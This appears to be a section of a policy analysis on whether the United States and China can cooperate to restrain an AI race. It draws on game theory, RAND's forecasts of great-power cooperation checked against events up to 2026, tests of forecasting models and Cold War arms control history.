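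This reasoning depends on two conditions that may not hold for AI. The other side must notice the cheating before the next round, which depends on verification, and there must be a next round in which to punish it. If one side could gain a permanent lead by racing ahead once, it would have no later punishment to fear.

Axelrod and Keohane did not think repetition was enough. In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, they write that the success of reciprocity, or answering like with like, depends on the institutions in which states negotiate and on how the issues are linked, and they describe perceptions as "always significant and often decisive".

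### Relative gains

Joseph Grieco thought this literature had misunderstood what states want. His *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) defends the realist school, which holds that states are wary of cooperating, even when nobody cheats, because there is no authority above them. In passages that the political scientist Lieshout quotes, Grieco argues that states aim above all to stop others from improving their relative capabilities, and will give up large absolute gains to do so.

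If each government in the single-round game subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own, the thresholds rise from 200 and 600 to about 667 and 2,000. If each subtracts all of its rival's payoff, only the gap between the two payoffs matters. A disaster that hurts both equally doesn't change that gap, so racing is the better choice whatever the value of D. Governments are unlikely to go that far, but even a moderate concern with relative gains makes a shared danger count for less.

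Duncan Snidal accepted that relative gains obstruct cooperation when there are only two states. He found that they matter much less when the initial situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, and less still when there are more than two competitors. The game supports his point about the initial situation. If D is 1,000 and each state subtracts only a fifth of its rival's payoff, the upper threshold rises to 950, and both states still choose restraint.

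Snidal's argument gives only limited reason for optimism about AI, because the United States and China are so far ahead that the contest is nearly between two players. Reciprocity is usually easier with few players, because each can see whom to reward or punish. Having only two leading powers therefore makes conditional restraint easier, but it also makes relative gains matter more. Theory alone doesn't settle which effect is stronger.

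Robert Powell's reply explained why states worry about relative gains. In his model, states care only about their absolute gains, but a state that falls behind may later be attacked. If war would do little enough damage to be a real option, a rival can use its relative gain to conquer the other state, and cooperation fails. Cooperation becomes possible again when war would be too destructive to be a real option.

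Fearon (1998) reached a similar view in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. He treats relative gains as a commitment problem, because a state cannot bind itself never to abuse the power that a deal would give it. On this account, hard bargaining over how to split the gains is poor evidence of a relative-gains problem. Grieco's cases were trade talks between the United States and the European Community, and Fearon found little sign that either side feared military threats or economic extortion.

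Such fear is much easier to find in the rivalry over AI, where the United States restricted chip sales partly because it worried about Chinese military use. Grieco's argument may therefore fit AI better than it fitted his trade cases.

### Bargaining before enforcement

Fearon's main argument is about the step before enforcement, in which states must choose one of many possible agreements. The simple games leave this step out. In them, "cooperate" is a single option, and the only problem is whether states will stick to it.

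The US and Chinese governments might both want to limit the computing power that companies can use to train a model. They could set the same ceiling for both countries or freeze each country at its present level, which would favour the one that is ahead. Both governments could prefer either deal to none and still disagree about which is better.

In Fearon's model, two states face this kind of choice between two deals. Each holds out for the one it prefers, and the lack of an agreement hurts both until one gives in. Carrying out the deal is then a repeated prisoner's dilemma. An agreement is more likely to hold if the states care about the future, can detect and answer violations quickly, would gain little by cheating, and would be much worse off without a deal. Between equally powerful states, an even-handed deal is easier to enforce than a lopsided one, because the side with the worse terms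 has more reason to cheat.

A long shadow of the future makes deals easier to enforce but harder to reach. If a deal will last for decades, so will the benefit of better terms, and a government that values next year nearly as much as this one loses little by holding out for them. Fearon gives an example in which the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. In the least efficient solution of the model, the states take a year on average to agree and have a 63% chance of settling within the first year. With a discount rate of 2%, the same formula gives an average wait of five years and an 18% chance of settling in the first.

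Danger and advantage have opposite effects here too. In Fearon's example, doubling the costs of having no deal cuts the average wait for one from a year to six months, while a bigger difference between the two deals lengthens the wait.

In a second version of the model, each state knows how much it loses by going without a deal but not how much its rival loses. States that lose less hold out longer and tend to get their way, and they prove that their losses are small by holding out. A government that badly wants an agreement on AI therefore has a reason to hide how much it wants one.

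Fearon admits that his result depends heavily on the assumption that only two deals are possible. If states can settle anywhere between those two deals and know each other's costs, in standard models they agree immediately. If costs are private, delay can return, but not in every solution. He claims only that a long future sometimes produces a stalemate where earlier theory would have predicted cooperation.

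If governments expect that nobody could enforce a deal, they have no reason to bargain seriously over its terms. They may instead discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague, or not talk at all. Outside observers therefore see serious negotiations mostly where the parties already think enforcement is feasible.

Fearon uses this to explain why studies of real negotiations rarely find much fear of cheating. A study of the 1978 economic summit in Bonn found little evidence that such fears had hampered the talks. For AI, a lack of serious bargaining could mean that the two governments have no common interest, or that they have one but see no way to enforce a deal.

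### RAND's model of the race to artificial general intelligence

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), by a different team at RAND, uses game theory to model a contest to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Two RAND mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950.

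The model has two identical countries. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. One of them will develop AGI first. That country receives A, and the other receives B, its gain from adopting the technology later.

If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first is x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm c when AGI arrives, which represents misuse, uncontrolled systems and conflict between great powers. Both countries know all these values and agree on them.

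If the rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That increase is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and accelerating costs c. If the gain is larger than the cost, both countries accelerate and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is larger, mutual restraint becomes stable, because neither country gains by breaking it.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. The gain from accelerating is 0.3 times 80, or 24. A shared cost of 10 is too small to prevent a race, but one of 30 makes restraint possible.

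Countries have little reason to race to AGI if the second country soon gets most of the same benefits as the first, because A − B is then small even if A is immense. They also have little reason to race if accelerating barely changes their odds of being first.

A high shared cost makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If one country accelerates, the other will incur c whatever it does, so it may as well accelerate too. Mutual racing is therefore also stable, even if c is enormous. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to.

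In this model, restraint is the better choice for a government when the probability that its rival will also show restraint is greater than the gain from accelerating divided by the shared loss, c. If the gain is 24 and the shared loss is 30, the government must be more than 80% sure of its rival. If the shared loss is 240, it need only be more than 10% sure. A greater shared danger therefore reduces the trust required but doesn't eliminate it.

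This differs from the worked game, in which a large enough D makes a state restrain itself even when its rival races. The difference arises because the worked game assumes that two racers are four times as likely to cause a disaster as one. If the chance of disaster were 20% with either one racer or two, no value of D would produce a game of chicken. Racing would always be the better choice while D was below 150, and above that the states would face a coordination game like RAND's.

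Abraham and colleagues call the game of chicken generally unrealistic for AGI, but that judgement holds only within their model. They acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one, which seems likely because there would be two careless projects instead of one. Their model also assumes that both countries suffer the full harm if one accelerates and the careful one still reaches AGI first, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that haste makes the technology dangerous.

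Another version of the model runs over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. If it doesn't, both countries earn an interim return from ordinary progress in AI. If each country picks one pace and keeps to it, restraint is easier to sustain when careful development earns a high interim return, AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, the first-mover advantage is modest and the shared cost is high. With a gain of 24 and a shared cost of 10, careful development would have to earn about 1.6 points more per round than accelerating alone to sustain restraint if AGI had a 10% chance of arriving each round, and 14 points more if the chance were 50%.

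Restraint becomes easier if each country can threaten to accelerate permanently once the other does. In the simplest case, where interim returns are the same at either pace, a country that cheats gains an edge only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. With the same numbers, the threat deters cheating as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 42%. A round is the time the rival needs to notice and react, so slow detection weakens the threat in much the same way as AGI being close. This kind of restraint would be weakest if both governments came to think AGI was imminent.

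Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China will race if both governments think the advantage outweighs the danger. If both think the danger is greater, they can cooperate, provided each can be confident about what the other is doing. They note that their model leaves out, among other things, differing perceptions and unequal payoffs. Those omissions are serious because the worked game suggests that a difference in beliefs can be enough to prevent mutual restraint.

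### How much the winner would gain

The case for racing to build AGI depends on how much better it is to come first than second. In a chapter for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that people exaggerate this difference. He thinks AGI is unlikely to undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is to let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army.

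To escape that threat, the country with AGI would need either a first strike that disarmed its opponent or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions. The opponent could add decoys, choose its moves at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. It could also get around missile defence by smuggling bombs in or sending them under water.

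Fearon cites North Korea as proof that size no longer decides such contests. Its population is 7% that of the United States and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. By the same logic, even a country made vastly richer by AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

If he is right, the military prize for winning the race is smaller than many people fear. In the worked game, this is like cutting the prize from 120 back to 80. Two governments that put D at 700 would then both choose restraint. A smaller prize would also weaken the case for worrying about relative gains, because in Powell's argument that worry depends on whether a rival can turn its gains into force.

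Fearon described a related limit in an earlier paper, *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018). Two states can cooperate by limiting their military competition, but only as far as a "war constraint" allows, because a state that arms too little may tempt the other to attack. Secure nuclear forces ought to loosen that constraint and leave more room for restraint in other technologies, including AI.

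The argument has gaps when applied to the United States and China. Fearon grants that AGI could help a country seize territory that is not vital to a nuclear-armed opponent, for example by improving China's targeting of American forces in an attack on Taiwan. An early lead in cyber operations might also give a real but temporary advantage. Military planners in both countries worry most about these contests, and an invasion of either homeland was never very likely. AGI could also bring great wealth, which governments want for its own sake.

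Leaders would also have to believe the argument. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends more on what decision-makers expect of AGI than on what it can do. A government that wrongly believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might still race, or even attack. Mueller adds that China's leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then put it to use faster themselves. If so, they would see much less advantage in being first than American leaders do.

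Fearon is more worried about individuals and small groups who might use AGI to make biological or chemical weapons. He thinks Washington and Beijing could share an interest in preventing this, much as Washington and Moscow came to share one in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But the same research has enormous peaceful benefits, and prohibited work would be very hard to detect. He expects even less cooperation against propaganda and subversion, which states are tempted to use themselves. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that might threaten security by acting on their own.

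## Forecasts compared with what happened

Game theory can explain why two governments might hold back or race, but not how often forecasts based on their interests and stakes are right. We can only measure that by comparing forecasts made in advance with what happened. RAND's ratings date from September 2020, so we can compare them with six years of events. Political scientists have also tested models with similar inputs on well over a hundred European Union decisions.

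### What would count as a fair test

RAND's ratings are hard to judge right or wrong. The "medium" rating for Russian cooperation on Ukraine covers a wide range of conduct and has no deadline or probability attached. Cohen and colleagues also rated the potential for cooperation, sometimes on condition that American policy changed, so a lack of cooperation does not prove a rating wrong, because the potential may have existed and gone unused.

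A fairer test would start from statements that a stranger could check, such as "On 31 December 2026, a treaty will limit the nuclear warheads that the United States and Russia deploy". Forecasters would give each statement a probability. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Over many questions, a method should average below 0.25, the score from saying 50% every time. It should also beat a simple rule such as "nothing will change", and the judges should not know which forecasts they are marking.

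RAND's ratings don't allow such a test. The closest alternative is to apply the study's own definitions of high, medium and low to what each government did between September 2020 and late 2026. Some of the resulting judgments are debatable, and anyone making them now already knows both the rating and the outcome.

### Russia: Ukraine and New START

Cohen and colleagues rated Russia "medium" on the future of Ukraine. They saw no room for agreement on whether Ukraine should join NATO or the EU. They saw some room for agreement on settling the conflict in the east on the basis of Minsk II, the 2015 peace plan, limiting the fighting and its humanitarian harm, and keeping the conflict from spreading.

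On 22 February 2022 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, declared that the Minsk agreements no longer existed, and two days later his army invaded Ukraine. The war was still going on when he met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 (DeCamp, 2026, *Trump, Putin, and Xi Hold Historic Trilateral Summit on APEC Sidelines*). Putin and Trump also met separately that day, and the Kremlin said they mainly discussed Ukraine. But the three leaders left the war out of their joint statement (Cole, 2026, *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit*).

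The hope that the conflict would not spread has held up better. American and Russian forces opened a direct line in the first days of the invasion to avoid accidental clashes, and NATO and Russia have not gone to war. But the rating was not borne out, because Russia ended the prospect of a Minsk settlement and started a far bigger war than the one RAND hoped to contain.

RAND also rated Russia "medium" on preventing nuclear arms races, and that rating proved much more accurate. In February 2021, five months after the RAND team finished, Washington and Moscow extended New START by five years. The two governments then met three times on strategic stability, but Washington broke off the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine. The treaty's inspections had stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19, and PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* reports that they never resumed.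 In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, he demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that arms control include Britain and France. He also promised to keep to the treaty's caps on weapons.

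In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's caps for another year after the treaty ended. Trump called this a "good idea", but Washington had not formally replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). Six days later, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

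RAND's "medium" rating of Russia's willingness to cooperate was borne out. Russia extended New START, suspended inspections under it and still promised to respect its caps, which fits RAND's definition of "medium" very well. But the United States did not answer Russia's last offer. American officials objected that the treaty did not cover Russia's shorter-range weapons or China's growing arsenal. RAND had not rated American willingness to cooperate, so its ratings did not predict this.

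### China's nuclear arsenal

China's rating on nuclear arms races was "low", which was clearly right for most of the period. Senior American and Chinese officials met to discuss nuclear weapons in November 2023, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that China chose not to continue the talks, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. The day after New START expired, China's disarmament ambassador again refused to join negotiations, repeating the argument that the two largest nuclear powers must cut their arsenals first. China kept expanding its own arsenal during this time. *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* (Feng, 2026) puts its stockpile at around 620 warheads and cites a US Defense Department estimate that it will probably pass 1,000 by the end of the decade.

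There was some movement in 2026, when the two governments held quiet talks about China's arsenal and an American allegation that China had carried out a nuclear test in June 2020. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that Washington was pushing for each side to visit the other's nuclear sites. CNN had reported that Beijing proposed visits to weapons laboratories, but Chinese officials denied this to the Arms Control Association (*Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization*, 2026). Then, in Shenzhen, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. In his published remarks, Xi did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first.

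Their statement sets out no steps towards limits, though, and Trump said afterwards that a deal would be hard to reach, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin* (2026). Feng argues that Beijing uses the promise of talks, and the threat to leave them, to win concessions from Washington. If that is right, even regular meetings would be weak evidence of cooperation. The "low" rating was borne out up to late 2026, but advance notice of missile launches or an actual exchange of visits would be better evidence of cooperation and would begin to count against it.

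The forecast was right despite the "yes" on alignment, because Beijing kept saying it opposed arms races while its arsenal grew.

### Fentanyl

The best test of China's "medium" rating on organised crime is fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most American overdose deaths in recent years. Chinese companies make many of the chemicals that Mexican traffickers use to produce it. Cohen and colleagues described China's cooperation on crime as often transactional and reported that experts doubted its promises to crack down on fentanyl sales.

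In August 2022 China suspended cooperation with the US on drug control because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, had visited Taiwan. Biden and Xi agreed to restart it in November 2023. A joint working group met the following January, and China imposed controls on three more fentanyl ingredients in September 2024. In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on Chinese goods over fentanyl, then cut them from 20% to 10% after meeting Xi in South Korea on 30 October. China responded in November by restricting exports of 13 drug-making chemicals to North America.

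This is medium cooperation, so the rating was accurate, as was the description "transactional". But China's interest in drug control and its stakes in it are unlikely to have changed much between 2022 and 2025, while its cooperation stopped, restarted and grew. These changes followed events involving Taiwan and tariffs. A forecaster who used only shared interests and stakes might have predicted the general level of cooperation but could not have foreseen the changes.

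### Iran

RAND's researchers gave both China and Russia a "medium" on Iran. Neither country wanted a nuclear-armed Iran, and both had tried to save the 2015 agreement limiting its nuclear programme after Trump withdrew from it in 2018. The researchers thought the two countries might help again, depending on how Washington approached the problem.

Washington did return to diplomacy in 2021, and China and Russia joined the talks in Vienna on reviving the Iran nuclear deal. In March 2022, with a text nearly ready, Russia held up the talks by demanding guarantees that sanctions over Ukraine would not affect its trade with Iran. Later that year Russia began attacking Ukraine with Iranian drones, and in January 2025 it signed a partnership treaty with Tehran. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. When Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions that September,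 China and Russia tried to delay it in the Security Council and then refused to recognise the sanctions. DeCamp reported that by November 2026 the United States and Iran were at war, with no end in sight.

Russia did not behave as its rating predicted. It began obstructing while Washington was still negotiating, so a lack of American diplomacy doesn't explain the forecast's failure. The result for China is unclear. China kept buying Iranian oil and opposing sanctions, but it had also opposed American sanctions before 2020, and RAND had still expected some help from it if the United States followed the right policy, which it did for only part of the period.

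### China and global stability

China's "high" rating for cooperation on global stability was based largely on UN peacekeeping. China still supplies more peacekeepers than any other permanent member of the Security Council, although fewer than in 2020. In November 2022, Xi joined Biden in opposing the use of nuclear weapons in Ukraine.

But a "high" rating requires more than this. Beijing gave Russia vital economic support throughout the war in Ukraine. After Pelosi's visit, it cut off several channels between the Chinese and American armed forces for more than a year, including some meant to prevent accidents. In Shenzhen in 2026, Xi, Putin and Trump declared themselves "committed to maintaining strategic stability and international security", in the text quoted by the Arms Control Association. AsiaOne's *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (2026)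 describes this as the end of an Asian trip that brought Trump few tangible victories. China's conduct since 2020 looks like "medium", so it did not match the rating.

Cohen and colleagues recognised that Washington saw Chinese and Russian support for oppressive regimes as destabilising, while Beijing and Moscow said much the same about American interventions. This is a serious disagreement on an issue marked "yes" for alignment.

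### Three right, three wrong

| Case | Alignment and stakes | Cooperation rating, 2020 | Conduct since | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, Russia | Mixed, high | Medium | Low | Not borne out |
| Nuclear arms races, Russia | Yes, high | Medium | Medium | Borne out |
| Nuclear arms races, China | Yes, medium | Low | Low | Borne out |
| Organised crime, China | Mixed, low | Medium | Medium | Borne out |
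| Iran, Russia | Mixed, medium | Medium | Low | Not borne out |
| Iran, China | Mixed, medium | Medium | Low or medium | Unclear |
| Global stability, China | Yes, low | High | Medium | Not borne out |

A forecaster who had answered "medium" in all seven cases, or "low" in all seven, would also have been right three times and wrong three times, with one case unclear. Seven cases are far too few to show that the RAND team had no skill, but they don't provide any evidence of skill either.

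All three wrong forecasts were too hopeful, even though the study called its own forecast gloomy. The errors are not independent, because the forecasts all involve the same few states and one surprise can upset several of them. The invasion of Ukraine accounts for the first error, did much to push Russia towards Iran, and made China's claim to be a force for stability harder to sustain.

Neither predictor does much better on its own. Excluding the unclear case, conduct reached "medium" in two of the three cases with shared interests and one of the three with mixed interests. It reached that level in both low-stakes cases, neither of the medium-stakes cases and one of the two high-stakes cases. With so few cases, changing a single verdict would alter the pattern.

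### Counting votes at the United Nations

Because RAND's "yes" ratings relied so heavily on official statements, it would be useful to measure alignment without having to interpret speeches. Political scientists often use votes in the UN General Assembly. The simplest measure is the share of resolutions on which two countries vote the same way, while other versions treat abstention as halfway between yes and no. The records go back to the 1940s and cover every pair of members, so researchers can compare thousands of cases using the same rule.

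A weakness of the score is that it depends on which subjects the Assembly votes on. Suppose two countries always disagree about Israel and the Palestinians and agree on half of everything else. In a year with two votes on that conflict and eight on other subjects, they agree on 4 resolutions out of 10. In a year with six votes on the conflict and four on other subjects, they agree on 2 out of 10, although neither has changed its position. Statistical methods can correct for much of this by tracking resolutions that recur from year to year.

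Scores based on UN General Assembly votes can't correct for how little governments give up by casting them. In February 2025 the United States voted with Russia against a resolution on Ukraine that European governments supported, while China abstained. Any voting score would record that as American and Russian interests moving closer, yet New START lapsed a year later, and the United States had not replied to Putin's offer. Votes also provide little information about a particular subject such as AI. In 2024 the Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one led by the United States and one by China, so neither would count towards a score.

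### Bueno de Mesquita's model

RAND's analysts judged each issue as a whole, without a formula for turning alignment and stakes into a forecast. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has used one since the 1980s. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) describes his original version, the expected utility model, and a more elaborate successor.

For the original, experts list everyone with a say in a decision and estimate each actor's position, salience and influence. Position is the outcome the actor is currently asking for, on a scale such as 0 to 100. Salience is how high a priority the issue is for the actor. Influence, or capability, is how far the actor could sway the others if everyone tried as hard as they could. The distance between two actors' positions is a finer version of RAND's alignment rating, and salience is close to stakes. RAND's study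 does not rate influence.

The model then takes the actors in pairs. Actor A decides whether to press B to accept A's position. The chance that B resists equals B's salience, S. If B resists, A wins with probability P, which depends on their relative power and on the support each expects from others. The value to A of pressing B is therefore

S × [P × value of winning + (1 − P) × value of losing] + (1 − S) × value of winning.

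If winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and A has a 60% chance of winning a contest, then pressing B is worth 0.88 to A when B's salience is 0.3, but only 0.64 when it is 0.9. A compares this with the value of leaving B alone, in which case B may stay put or move towards the middle of the group. The model repeats the calculation for every pair and from both sides.

In this model, higher stakes make an actor harder to move from its position, as they would if the actor were protecting an advantage. A shared danger would push the actor towards a deal, but the formula has no separate term for it.

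The newer version partly fills this gap by adding a fourth input, which Bueno de Mesquita calls resolve. It runs from 0, for an actor that refuses any compromise, to 100, for one that would accept any terms to get an agreement. Actors also start out unsure whether their opponents prefer coercion to compromise and whether they would fight back, and they revise those beliefs as they bargain.

### The 90% claim

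Bueno de Mesquita reports that the original model was accurate about 90% of the time in more than 1,700 cases, citing evaluations by Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst. An article from the Hoover Institution, where Bueno de Mesquita has been a senior fellow, quotes Feder as saying that the CIA tested the model on "scores of issues" before the events took place. This is a strength because forecasts made in advance can't be adjusted to fit the outcome. But "scores" suggests far fewer than 1,700, and it is not clear how many of the other cases were also tested in advance.

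Bueno de Mesquita concedes that most published assessments of his model's accuracy don't explain how they measured it. The forecasting researcher Kesten Green wrote in 2002 that, in Feder's evaluation, the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90% of the time. If so, the model may have added nothing to what they already knew.

Bueno de Mesquita replies that Green left out half of the comparison. Feder distinguished between forecasts that got the direction right and those that hit the "bull's eye". The model and the analysts both got the direction right about 90% of the time, but the model hit the bull's eye in about 60% of cases and the analysts in about half as many. Feder also found that when the two disagreed, the model was right.

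The reply is a good one if Feder's scoring was sound, but it also changes the claim. The 90% success rate is less impressive given that the analysts achieved it without the model, which suggests that the direction of most outcomes was not hard to guess. The model seems to have contributed precision. That would fit the view of Bueno de Mesquita (2010) that experts know many facts but don't necessarily have a reliable way of turning them into predictions.

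### Decisions in the European Union

Open competition between models is better evidence because anyone can see the inputs, forecasts and outcomes. In *The European Union Decides* (2006), Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König ran one on 162 issues that had come before the EU. For each issue, experts placed the actors on a scale from 0 to 100 and estimated how much each one cared. The researchers measured error as the distance between a model's forecast and the EU's decision, so a forecast of 60 for an outcome of 80 was off by 20 points.

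Achen also tested a much simpler forecast, an average of the actors' opening positions that gave more weight to those with more influence and higher salience. If three equally influential governments want 0, 50 and 100, with salience of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, the forecast is (0.8 × 0 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × 100) ÷ 1.6, or 37.5, compared with an unweighted average of 50. This calculation does not model threats, proposals or beliefs, but Achen found that it did at least as well as any of the complex models in the competition.

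Bueno de Mesquita later ran his new model on the same 162 issues. These are the errors he reports when every actor has equal influence.

| Method | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita's new model | 12.7 | 22.8 |
| Weighted average of positions | 14.4 | 22.5 |
| Weighted median position | 20.0 | 28.2 |
| Bueno de Mesquita's original model | 20.5 | 30.2 |

The original model, which had the 90% record, was the least accurate. The new model was about as accurate as the weighted average. A rival model by Gerald Schneider and colleagues, which assumes that actors bargain cooperatively and accounts for how much each one cares, had the lowest mean error on these issues, at 19.5 points.

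None of these errors is small. Always guessing 50 would miss by 25 points on average if outcomes were spread evenly along the scale, but by much more if many outcomes were at the ends, so 25 is an imperfect benchmark here. The large gap between median and mean errors shows that the better methods often came close but sometimes missed badly, as happens when an average is used to predict outcomes that fall at one of two extremes.

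Bueno de Mesquita argues that the EU is the wrong place to test his models because they are meant for contests in which the players might coerce one another. EU governments meet constantly and trade support on one issue for support on another. For 125 of the 162 issues, the EU already had a policy that it could keep if talks failed. On the other 37, where he expected harder bargaining, his new model had a mean error of 16.9 points, a modest improvement on the weighted average's 19.4. He invented the model himself and was working with known outcomes.

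Experts had also estimated resolve for nine further issues. With those estimates, the new model's mean error was 8.9 points, against 11.8 for the weighted average. When he replaced them with the same middling value for everybody, the error rose to 22.2. Nine issues is a very small sample, but the result suggests that forecasters need to know how ready a government is to compromise, as well as how much it cares about an issue.

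### From Brussels to Washington and Beijing

These tests give forecasters good reason to write down positions and salience and combine them by a simple rule, but much less reason to expect the same accuracy between rivals. The EU studies tested predictions of where on a scale a decision would fall, and every issue had an outcome to score. Between the United States and China, the main uncertainty is usually whether they will reach an agreement at all.

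The weighted average of the two sides' positions is a poor forecast for the nuclear talks. According to Trump, China says it would stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own, and he finds deep cuts hard to accept. If the American position is zero and the two sides have equal weight, the average forecasts an American cut of 1,000 warheads, but no such deal is in sight. The average is a sensible forecast only where something forces the parties to settle. An EU government that loses a vote may have to accept a compromise it dislikes, but neither Washington nor Beijing can outvote the other.

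The number of governments also matters. When a forecast averages more than a dozen, an expert who places one too high may be offset by another who places a second too low. With only two governments, each misjudgement affects the forecast directly. The inputs for a US–China forecast are also likely to be worse, since officials in Brussels tell each other and outside researchers a good deal about what they want, while RAND's team never got to interview anyone in Beijing.

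The methods may be more useful for forecasting politics within each country than negotiations between the two. Bueno de Mesquita intends his model for domestic politics as well, and a dispute inside the American government over chip exports looks more like an EU negotiation than a summit does. Several agencies and companies with known positions deal with one another all the time, and somebody will eventually decide. Forecasting what each government will settle on would not predict a deal between them, but it would give the forecaster better starting positions than their public statements do.

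## Cold War agreements on dangerous technology

Writers on AI often argue from the nuclear age rather than from models of cooperation. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, quotes the Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis, who asks whether AI has reached a point like September 1945, the month after the atomic bombings of Japan. The Cold War resembles US–China relations more closely than the EU does in one respect, because Washington and Moscow could always walk away without a deal, as Washington and Beijing can.

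In each of the six episodes below, the United States and the Soviet Union faced a danger that both governments acknowledged, at least in public. Four of the episodes produced something useful, and two ended in failure.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and many people expected any future major war to wipe out cities. Consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would have them all if the scheme collapsed.

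President Harry Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal at the UN, and Baruch toughened it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that violators would face swift punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Soviet resources would be surveyed first, and the Americans would give up their bombs only later. Zaidi and Dafoe call this order a "hidden U.S. veto" because Washington could learn Soviet secrets and then pull out. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban first, with all atomic weapons destroyed within three months and enforcement measures to follow.

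The United States and the Soviet Union both had an interest in avoiding an atomic arms race, but each had much to lose from an agreement. American officials relied on the bomb because their postwar army was too small to defend Europe against a Soviet invasion. In August 1945, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would not have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

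Many American officials also thought the danger was distant. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, doubted that the Soviet Union could soon use its low-grade uranium, but the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949.

Soviet public statements moved towards the American position. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned Moscow that its case looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Within weeks Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and he approved a call for permanent inspection bodies. An analyst rating alignment from official statements, as RAND's team later did, would have seen the two sides converging, even though Stalin's bomb programme continued.

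In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council ensured the plan went no further. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes.

### Locks and the hotline

The United States first adopted locks for its nuclear weapons because officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that a deranged soldier might fire one. The National Security Archive reports that President John F. Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies in Europe until there were plans to fit the weapons with permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone without the code from setting off a warhead.

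Washington and Moscow each had good reason to want locks on the other's weapons as well as its own, since an unauthorised launch by either side could have hit the other's cities. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech on arms control. He explained the idea and its purpose but did not provide blueprints, although popular accounts describe the United States as sharing its designs. Washington gave up very little by sharing the idea, because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful or a missile more accurate.

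There was no agreement, and neither side checked the other's weapons. The Soviet Union fitted locks of its own, but it already kept its warheads under tight central control, and it is hard to know how much it was following the American example. The case shows that a government will help a rival with safety when it gives up almost nothing by doing so, but it is weak evidence that the help changed the rival's conduct.

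The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. Officials had discussed the idea since 1954, but according to PNND, a network of legislators working for nuclear disarmament, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 finally led to the agreement. The crisis brought both leaders close to a nuclear war that neither wanted, and some of their messages to each other took about half a day to send, decode and translate.

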